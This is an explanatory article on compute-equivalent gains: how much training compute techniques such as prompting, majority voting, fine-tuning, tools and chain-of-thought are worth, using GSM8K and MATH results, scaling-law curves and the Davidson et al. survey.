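# Compute-equivalent gains: what prompting, sampling and scaffolding are worth in training compute

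## Training compute, math benchmarks and the ways to improve a finished model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. A developer who wants a better model can train a larger one on more text, which takes a great deal of computing. Anyone with access to a finished model can also raise its scores by asking it to reason step by step, sampling many answers and choosing one, or connecting it to a calculator or web browser. Researchers measure such a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. This factor depends on how they count compute and which test they use. Many published figures come from two collections of math problems, GSM8K and MATH.

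### Counting the arithmetic

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters each time to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next.

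Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for how much arithmetic this takes. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations. Training adds a pass backwards through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much, 4N. This makes 6N operations per training token, and for a training run over D tokens

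$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Present models use more. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶, some 300 times GPT-3's total, according to a company statement that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites. That ceiling includes the later stages of training.

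Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so inference compute is about 2N per token. For GPT-3 that is 350 billion operations per token, and 7 × 10¹³ for a 200-token answer. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D: GPT-3 would have to process 900 billion tokens, or 4.5 billion answers of that length, before running it had cost as much arithmetic as training it. So a technique that makes each answer a hundred times more expensive can still be very cheap next to a new training run, provided one doesn't need many answers. (The 2N rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. It grows with the length of the text, so the rule understates the cost of very long outputs.)

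### Why scores rise with training compute

Training directly lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

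A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, which does not guarantee a higher test score. The two are linked because text contains the results of thinking. To reliably predict the last line of a worked solution, a model in effect has to get the sum right. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many other methods in modern AI mostly make use of an ability that comes from this simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Loss is also useful to model developers. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the main training run on general text.

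Like more compute, better data and better algorithms lower loss, so a curve relating compute to scores describes only one family of models trained in one way. The rate at which loss falls can also change abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used the losses Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their chart plots loss against release date, so it cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

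### Spending a compute budget well

Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, the same compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and the two will not perform equally well. Training is compute-optimal when the developer chooses the N and D that give the lowest loss for that budget.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for that choice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods fits the loss with the formula

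$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. With the product ND fixed, the loss is lowest where one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens would help equally, that is, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives values that reproduce the usual rule of thumb: with both exponents at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio comes to 20 tokens per parameter.

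This overturned earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who would have used ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply each by about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with roughly the same compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks and, because it was a quarter of the size, took much less compute to run. The table applies the 6ND rule to the sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list.

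| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |

(Their own figure for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³, which gives an idea of how rough the rule is.)

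In comparisons, "ten times the training compute" has a definite meaning only if developers use the compute well. Few real models are exactly compute-optimal. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on far too little text for their size. Many later developers have deliberately done the opposite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model costs less to run afterwards.

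### GSM8K and MATH

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, paraphrased here, a kennel houses three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3, and the task is to find how much food the kennel needs for a week.

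1. The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day.
2. The bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms a day.
3. Together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day.
4. In a week they eat 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms.

Cobbe and colleagues gave this problem to the largest GPT-3 after fine-tuning it (training it briefly further) on the GSM8K training problems. The model multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and answered 56. Each calculation is correct, but the model left out the number of dogs. In a multi-step problem, one mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong.

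MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One fairly easy problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, made up of six pairs of different colors and one pair of yellows. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students 20 of the problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

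Both tests are appealing partly because a computer can grade them. A GSM8K solution ends in a single number, and a MATH solution gives its final answer in a marked box under strict formatting rules, so a short program can compare the answer with the key. Nobody has to judge the reasoning, which makes it practical to score thousands of sampled solutions. However, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning also counts as correct.

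The early models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent, and making them larger barely helped. Their GPT-2 models went from 5.4 percent at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9 percent at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take another 26 tenfold increases, which agrees with the paper's estimate of around 10³⁵ parameters. The outlook for GSM8K was better, but Cobbe and colleagues still extrapolated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of the problems.

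These extrapolations were possible only because both teams published results for several model sizes, which is the third reason the two tests became the usual testbed. Those results show how scores improve with scale alone. Anyone with a new technique can compare its score with them and work out how much larger a model would have to be to match it without the technique.

The extrapolations failed badly as forecasts because they assumed that only model size would change. *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80 percent on GSM8K with models of only 1.3 billion parameters, over seven million times smaller than the 2021 estimate. It used a large set of artificial training problems and a verifier, a second model that judges whether a proposed solution is right. The result still depended partly on scale, since the much stronger GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training problems and their solutions.

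### Where the scores stand in 2026

Both tests are now close to their ceilings. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K in 2023 and that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, reached 94.8 percent on MATH in 2024. The top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which uses a sample of 500 MATH problems, was 96.4 percent in January 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a historical baseline. The reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MATH-500 score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which describes such omissions as often deliberate.

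Some of the rise may come from memorization, since the problems have been public for years and Vals AI raises the possibility that developers trained their models on the test questions. Model size also predicts scores much less well than it once did. On the same leaderboard, the 20-billion-parameter GPT OSS 20B scored 94.2 percent, while the older 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 71.4 percent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports more broadly that the best small models overtook many large ones on the hardest MATH problems, while large models kept more of their lead on a test of knowledge.

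When every strong model scores about 95 percent on a test, the test can no longer measure how much a new technique adds. Gains measured on GSM8K and MATH therefore mostly apply to models from about 2021 to 2024, whose scores still had room to improve.

### The kinds of enhancement

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define post-training enhancements as techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and sort them into five kinds. Prompting changes the model's input text, for instance by adding a few solved examples or a request to think step by step. Solution choice means generating many candidate answers and submitting one, which can be selected by a vote or a verifier. Tool use gives the model a calculator, a search engine or a web browser, usually after fine-tuning the model to use it. A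 scaffold is a program that passes the model's output to further model calls, tools or a memory, often so that the system works as an agent. Finally, developers can improve the fine-tuning data by cleaning it or by having a stronger model write explanations for a weaker one to learn from.

The kinds overlap, and people combine them, as *TinyGSM* did with artificial data and a verifier, but they are harder to compare. If a better prompt adds ten points on MATH and a web browser adds ten points on a general knowledge quiz, the scores don't show which improvement is bigger, or whether either comes close to the gain from a training run ten times larger.

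Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a verifier did slightly better on GSM8K than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so they estimated that the verifier was worth about a 30-fold increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general measure, using training compute instead of size. They warned that more training compute tends to improve a model at many tasks at once, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic, so a small model that matches a large one on GSM8K may still be far behind it on other tasks.

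## How a compute-equivalent gain is calculated

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement, on a particular test, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* that a model trained with the same compute reaches with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.
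4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model that took 10²² FLOP to train scores 30 percent, and a better prompt raises its score to 40 percent. If a model without that prompt would need 5 × 10²² FLOP of training to score 40 percent, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5.

The definition assumes compute-optimal training, so C is the least training compute with which a plain model can reach p. The ratio excludes any compute the enhancement uses for fine-tuning or extra inference, which Davidson and colleagues list separately. A CEG applies only to one test and one family of models, because another family would have a different baseline curve, which relates training compute to score for plain models.

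Nearly all the difficulty is in step 3, because it involves a model that usually doesn't exist. One could train larger and larger plain models until one scored p*, but few research groups can afford that. Without training any models or running any tests, Davidson and colleagues worked out C′ from scores in the papers that introduced each enhancement, either by comparing pairs of models or by fitting a curve.

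### Lower bounds from pairs of models

Sometimes a small model with the enhancement outscores a larger one without it. Because the larger model still falls short of p*, C′ must be greater than the larger model's training compute, and so

$$\text{CEG} > \frac{C(M_L)}{C(M_E)}$$

where M_L is the larger plain model and M_E the smaller enhanced one.

Minerva, a math model from Google, is an example. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took the PaLM language models, which have about 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and trained each one further on math web pages and scientific papers. They kept the mathematical symbols and formatting in these texts, many of which ordinary text cleaning strips out. The smallest Minerva scored 14.1 percent on MATH, while the largest PaLM without this extra training scored 8.8 percent. Google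 had trained every PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to parameter count, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest PaLM used 67 times as much compute as the smallest. The fine-tuning therefore has a CEG above 67 on MATH.

This bound assumes only that more compute doesn't lower the baseline score. But it doesn't show how far above 67 the true figure is, and no pair of PaLM models could have produced a higher bound. This is why the same few numbers recur in the survey. Its bounds of 26 for few-shot prompting and for verifiers are both the ratio between two sizes of GPT-3, and its bound of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting is the ratio between two sizes of PaLM. These figures depend on which models a company trained as well as on the technique.

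When the enhanced model loses narrowly, Davidson and colleagues treat the compute ratio as a rough estimate instead of a bound. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 52.4 percent on GSM8K, while the largest PaLM, which used about nine times the compute, scored 56.5 percent, so the gain from fine-tuning is somewhat less than 9×. When several pairs of models qualify on one test, the researchers normally keep the pair with the highest ratio. This makes sense if the gain is the same at every model size, because the highest lower bound is then the most informative. If the gain varies with size, the rule selects the size at which the enhancement did best.

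### Reading the gain off a fitted curve

With scores for plain models of at least three sizes, one can fit a baseline curve f that turns training compute into a score, and then run it backwards:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(P(M_E))}{C(M_E)}$$

Here P(M_E) is the enhanced model's score, and f⁻¹ converts it into the training compute a plain model would need to match it. This gives a specific amount of compute instead of a bound, and that amount can be far more than anyone has used to train a plain model.

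Researchers use the same calculation for changes to training itself, with loss in place of a test score. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measures the harm done by training on repeated text. For runs without repetition, it fits the curve

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^{5}\, C^{-0.317}$$

and inverts it to find how much compute such a run would have needed to reach the loss of a run with repetition. At the largest scale, the worst amount of repetition gave a CEG of about 0.67, meaning that a third of the compute had gone to waste. The difference in loss looks much less serious. On this curve a run of 10²⁰ FLOP ends at a loss of 2.67, and one that wastes a third of that compute ends at 2.71.

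Loss falls smoothly enough with training compute for a simple curve to fit it well. Test scores are more irregular, and can stay flat over a wide range of compute or even fall. Davidson and colleagues advise treating estimates from simple fitted curves cautiously.

### Why the slope matters

For test scores, the simplest baseline curve is a straight line in the logarithm of compute,

$$p = a + b \log_{10} C$$

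where b is the number of percentage points that plain models gain from each tenfold increase in training compute. If an enhancement adds Δ points, a plain model has to climb the same Δ points along this line. That takes Δ/b tenfold increases, and so

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta/b}$$

A gain of 10 points is equivalent to 3.2× the training compute on a test where b is 20, 100× where b is 5, and 100,000× where b is 2. The enhancement affects only Δ, because the slope b depends on how much plain models' scores on that test rise with more training compute.

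Minerva is a useful example because Lewkowycz and colleagues tried it on four tests. These were GSM8K, MATH, the science and math part of MMLU (a multiple-choice test), and OCWCourses (272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses). They also tried majority voting, in which the model samples many solutions to a problem (256 on MATH, for the smallest Minerva) and submits the most common answer. In the table, the slope comes from a straight line through the scores of the three plain PaLM models, and the CEGs come from Davidson and colleagues.

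| Test | Slope b for plain PaLM | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B | Minerva 8B with voting | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG of fine-tuning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29 points | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 20 points | 22.0% | 35.6% | 43.4% | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses | 3.1 points | 1.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH | 4.1 points | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

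In percentage points, the smallest Minerva improved by almost the same amount on GSM8K and MATH. Fine-tuning added 12.1 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH, and fine-tuning with voting added 24.3 and 23.9. Yet the CEG with voting is 6 on one test and 1,200,000 on the other. Practically all of this difference comes from the slope. Plain PaLM models improved quickly with size on GSM8K and hardly at all on MATH. (The 5 for GSM8K looks somewhat high for this model, since 12.1 points at a slope of 29 come to 2.6×. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva gained 19.4 points, which gives 4.6×.)

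Taken literally, the figure of 1,200,000 means that a plain PaLM would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute to score 25 percent on MATH, about 500 times the ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line extrapolation is the reason. The same kind of extrapolation led Hendrycks and colleagues to expect that 40 percent on MATH would take 10³⁵ parameters.

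One reason to distrust the line is that plain PaLM still scored close to zero on MATH, and curves tend to be flat near zero before they steepen. PaLM's score rose by 3.4 points per tenfold increase in training compute between the two smaller models and by 4.7 between the two larger ones. The gain of 23.9 points is worth about 120,000× with a slope of 4.7 and more than ten million× with a slope of 3.4, so the estimate varies about a hundredfold depending on which two models the line is drawn through.

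Errors in the fitted slope affect high CEGs more than low ones, because the slope is in the exponent. If the true slope is 10 percent steeper than the fitted one, a CEG of 5 falls to 4.3, but one of 1,200,000 falls to about 340,000. The lower bound of 67 for fine-tuning on MATH doesn't have this problem, and Davidson and colleagues use it in their summary table. But the same table gives more than 2,000 for fine-tuning with voting on the two math tests. No pair of PaLM models could support a bound that high, so it must come from the fitted lines.

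### Catching up and saving compute

The formula above measures how much more compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. Davidson and colleagues point out that the CEG could just as validly be defined by how much less compute an enhanced model could use and still match a plain one. The two definitions give the same value only if the enhancement is worth the same factor at every scale.

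Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide a clear case where it is not. They studied methods of training rather than post-training enhancements, and compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained small versions of both, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the loss of each. After subtracting 1.9, the loss that they estimate no model could avoid, the curves are

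$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 39.7\, C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 86.2\, C^{-0.093}$$

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage grows too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

A transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP reaches a loss that an LSTM would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match, or 15 times as much compute. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP reaches a loss that a transformer could match with about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about a seventh as much. Both results come from the same two curves, and at any one level of loss there is only one ratio between the two designs. The factors of 15 and 7 differ because they are measured at different levels of loss, the first set by the transformer's budget and the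 second by the LSTM's.

The slope formula shows why the two answers diverge. At a given budget, the enhanced model leads by Δ points. To find the compute needed to catch up, one divides Δ by the slope of the plain curve. To find the compute saved, one divides the same Δ by the slope of the enhanced curve:

$$\text{catching up} = 10^{\Delta/b_{\text{plain}}} \qquad \text{saving} = 10^{\Delta/b_{\text{enhanced}}}$$

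The two definitions give very different results for Minerva. At 540 billion parameters, fine-tuning without voting raised the score on MATH by 24.8 points. Plain PaLM gains about 4 points from a tenfold increase in compute, so by one definition fine-tuning is worth more than a millionfold increase. The three Minerva models gain about 11 points per tenfold increase, so by the other definition fine-tuning saves a factor of about 200. A developer who wants to know how little compute a small fine-tuned model would need to match PaLM-540B on MATH should use the figure of 200. It also takes much less extrapolation, because it refers to a model with about a third of the smallest Minerva's compute, while the other figure refers to one with a million times the compute of the largest PaLM.

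Gundlach and colleagues use the savings form and treat the CEG as a function of compute instead of a single number. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also uses the savings form, explaining a CEG of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute. Davidson and colleagues use the catching-up form. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires knowing which form each one uses and at what scale.

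### When the gain depends on scale

A method's advantage is usually called scale-dependent if it grows with compute and scale-independent if it stays the same. A scale-independent advantage needs to be measured only once, at any convenient scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) gives the example of a scale-dependent method that might be worth 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000× at 10²⁵ FLOP, which researchers could learn only by testing it at many scales.

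Some improvements give a constant gain, while others give a gain that grows with compute. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, while estimates of the transformer's gain at larger scales reach 10× to 50×. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes newer design changes whose advantage also grows with compute, the largest reaching 1.55× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it notes that constant improvements are more common.

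Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale dependence explains most of the measured progress in training methods. Earlier work had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the small-scale experiments that Gundlach and colleagues ran, all the changes they tested had a combined gain of less than 10×. When they extended their curves to 2023 levels of training compute, about 10²² FLOP, and added estimates from other papers, the total came to 3,360×. Two scale-dependent changes made up 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended.

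That total is as sensitive to slope as the Minerva figures are. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An essay from the research organization Epoch AI calls the argument plausible but objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated results from below 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³, where the scale dependence could be different. The experiments give good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large it becomes.

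When a gain changes with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the network processes each token. These models become about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to ordinary transformers, assuming mixture of experts is worth a constant 2×. The yearly improvement over LSTMs requires no new inventions, only more compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

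The evidence is thinner for post-training enhancements. Forethought knows of no work that gives a clean function from compute to CEG for them, though it thinks the training behind reasoning models probably does depend on scale. Davidson and colleagues observe that larger models often benefit more, and they calculate each CEG only at the scale of the original experiment. The Minerva results show that whether larger models gain more can depend on the test. Fine-tuning the three models, from smallest to largest, added 12.6, 23.2 and 24.8 points on MATH, but 12.1, 19.4 and 2.3 on GSM8K. The largest model was fine-tuned on 26 billion tokens, against 164 billion for the smallest, which may explain part of the drop on GSM8K. Anyone extrapolating from the two smaller models would have predicted a large gain for the largest on both tests.

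### Other sources of error

A baseline that is not compute-optimal distorts the CEG, usually upwards. PaLM-540B, like GPT-3 and Gopher, was undertrained. It was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, against the recommended 20, while the smallest PaLM was trained on about 90. Since every PaLM was trained on the same text, the extra compute for the larger ones went entirely into more parameters. This makes the baseline curve flatter than a compute-optimal one, which raises the CEG.

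The loss formula from the previous section shows roughly how much this matters. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues take from Hoffmann and colleagues, PaLM-540B's loss includes a penalty of 0.04 for its limited size and 0.19 for its limited text. A model with a better balance of size and text could have reached the same loss with about 3.7 times less compute, which would cut the lower bound of 67 for Minerva on MATH to about 18. With the later constants behind the 20-token rule, the bound would fall only to about 45. Both figures assume that models with equal loss do equally well on MATH. The gain remains large either way, but Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates for chain-of-thought prompting when they repeated the calculation with models that they expected to be less undertrained.

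The CEG can also come out too low. If a developer trains the small model on far more text than is optimal and the large one on the right amount, the large model looks better per unit of compute than it should. Many recent small models were trained this way. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Comparing models from different families adds noise, because they differ in design and training data as well as compute. This affects two of the 13 estimates in the survey. One concerns Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute, so the CEG of 10 that Davidson and colleagues report for this technique is a guess. They reasoned that ChatGPT probably used between 4 and 24 times as much training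 compute as Orca, and took the geometric midpoint.

The choice of tests matters too. People who introduce a technique have a reason to report the tests on which it does best, and to compare it with a larger plain model only when the comparison is flattering. A CEG can't be calculated without that comparison, so the published data probably favor techniques and tests with high CEGs. The survey is also selective, because it draws on one paper per enhancement and reports the tasks that Davidson and colleagues considered most representative, leaving out, for example, those graded by a language model.

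Finally, a plain model can't do some tasks however much it is trained. For example, a model trained only on old text can't reliably give today's date, but one with access to a calendar can look it up. In the formula, the slope b is then zero and the CEG is infinite, although the calendar has made the model no better at anything else. Agents raise the same problem, since a plain language model of any size can't run code or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for several scaffolds and suggest comparing one agent with another instead. The problem is milder on tests where plain models improve slowly, but a high CEG there may still mainly reflect how little more training raises the score.

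### What the survey found

Davidson and colleagues analyzed 14 examples from all five kinds of enhancement. Most had a CEG above 5 on at least one relevant test, and many were above 20. In a shorter summary, they give the typical range as 5 to 30. A technique that helped on one test often did little on others. For instance, a model that had learned to use several tools beat one with about 20 times its training compute on math and factual questions, but showed no significant improvement at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

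The one-time compute was small in comparison. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01 percent, and prompting needs no fine-tuning. Minerva took the largest share, which Davidson and colleagues put at about 10 percent, based on the chip-hours for the largest model. The smallest Minerva model, which accounts for most of its CEGs, took about 21 percent when measured in tokens. The extra inference compute varied much more, from none for many techniques to around 100 times as much for some that sample or search through many answers. None of these figures include human work, such as writing demonstrations or labeling solutions.

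The highest CEGs came from combinations of techniques, such as fine-tuning with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, so that multiplying their separate gains would overstate the combined gain, but they found too little data to check. Experiments on training methods by Gundlach and colleagues support this suspicion. Multiplying the separate gains of the changes that lead from their LSTM to a modern transformer predicted a 21.7× improvement, but they measured only 7.9×.

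This matters because forecasters multiply such factors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs and better training methods together raise "effective compute" by more than ten times a year, and cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements contribute a further factor of three. It cautions that nearly all the enhancements in the research it draws on date from 2022 and 2023, a short record from which to infer a long-run trend.

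Davidson and colleagues don't claim high confidence in any single estimate. They argue that many noisy estimates can still be informative in aggregate, and that together theirs show techniques that need little compute delivering improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more training compute. Aggregating helps with independent errors, like the guess about ChatGPT's compute, because some will be too high and others too low, but it doesn't help with errors that most of the estimates share. Undertrained baselines, tests that favour the technique and the habit of keeping the highest ratio all make the estimates too high. Many of the figures are also lower bounds that could not have exceeded the ratio between the largest and smallest models available, which makes them too low. There is no good way to tell from published scores how far these biases cancel out. It is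 much safer to claim that a technique needing little compute can be worth a severalfold increase in training compute on a test that suits it than to rely on the cutoffs of 5 and 20.

Davidson and colleagues propose an experiment that could avoid most of these problems. It would test each size of model in a single compute-optimal family with and without the enhancement, using tests chosen in advance. The curves for the two versions would show how much more training compute the unenhanced model needs to match the enhanced one, how much compute the enhancement saves, and whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale.

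## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out the intermediate steps of a solution before it gives the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique and tested models of several sizes with and without it. These tests are fairly close to the experiment Davidson and colleagues propose, although the models weren't compute-optimal.

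### A plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt

Putting a few solved problems before a new one shows a model what kind of answer to give. If the answers in the prompt are short, the model will usually give a short answer too. Wei and colleagues kept the questions but added a few sentences of working to each answer, so that the model would be likely to continue with a worked solution. This table is a shortened version of their example, which has one solved problem in the prompt.

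| | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problem | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The same |
| Its answer | 11 | Two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New problem | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's output | 27 | After using 20, it has 23 − 20 = 3 apples, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

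Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved problems by hand and used the same eight on four of their five collections of math problems. The wording made some difference. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5 percent on GSM8K with examples that gave only the answers and 14.3 percent with examples that showed the working. When two other people wrote the working, it scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent, and with a terser version it scored 11.1 percent. On a different task, reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write examples that worked, while a third wrote some that produced perfect results.

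### Why written steps help

A transformer computes each token by passing information through a stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once but can only build on results from the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can follow one another before the model produces a token. If the model answers the apple problem directly, it has to subtract and then add within that limit. If it first writes "3", that number becomes part of its input, and the next pass through the layers can start from there.

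*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of this idea for transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without written steps, such a model can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits of logic gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided the size of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. Because those gates can form one long chain, the model can do more serial computation by writing more steps.

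They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a model can do in parallel. The other three were composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit, which probably require serial work, according to standard conjectures. Composing permutations is like following a ball under shuffled cups, where the position after the tenth swap depends on the position after the ninth. On the serial tasks, models that answered directly needed very many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps needed only a few.

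The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares different rates at which the number of steps can grow with the length of the input.

If the number of chain-of-thought steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate a finite automaton, a machine that updates its state with every symbol it reads. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because the written tokens record the history of the computation.

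These proofs are about what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, but training may not find those parameters. They also apply to inputs that grow without limit, whereas a GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps and a large model has dozens of layers. The theory alone therefore doesn't explain why large models failed at such short problems.

Wei and colleagues used LaMDA to test other explanations for the gain. To see whether the extra computation from producing more tokens was enough, they had the model write a row of dots before the answer. It scored 6.4 percent on GSM8K, about the same as with plain examples. To see whether the working helps by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they had it write the working after the answer, and it scored 6.1 percent. Writing only an equation gave 5.4 percent, although this did help on problems with one or two steps. The gain on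 GSM8K thus depended on putting the steps into words before giving the answer.
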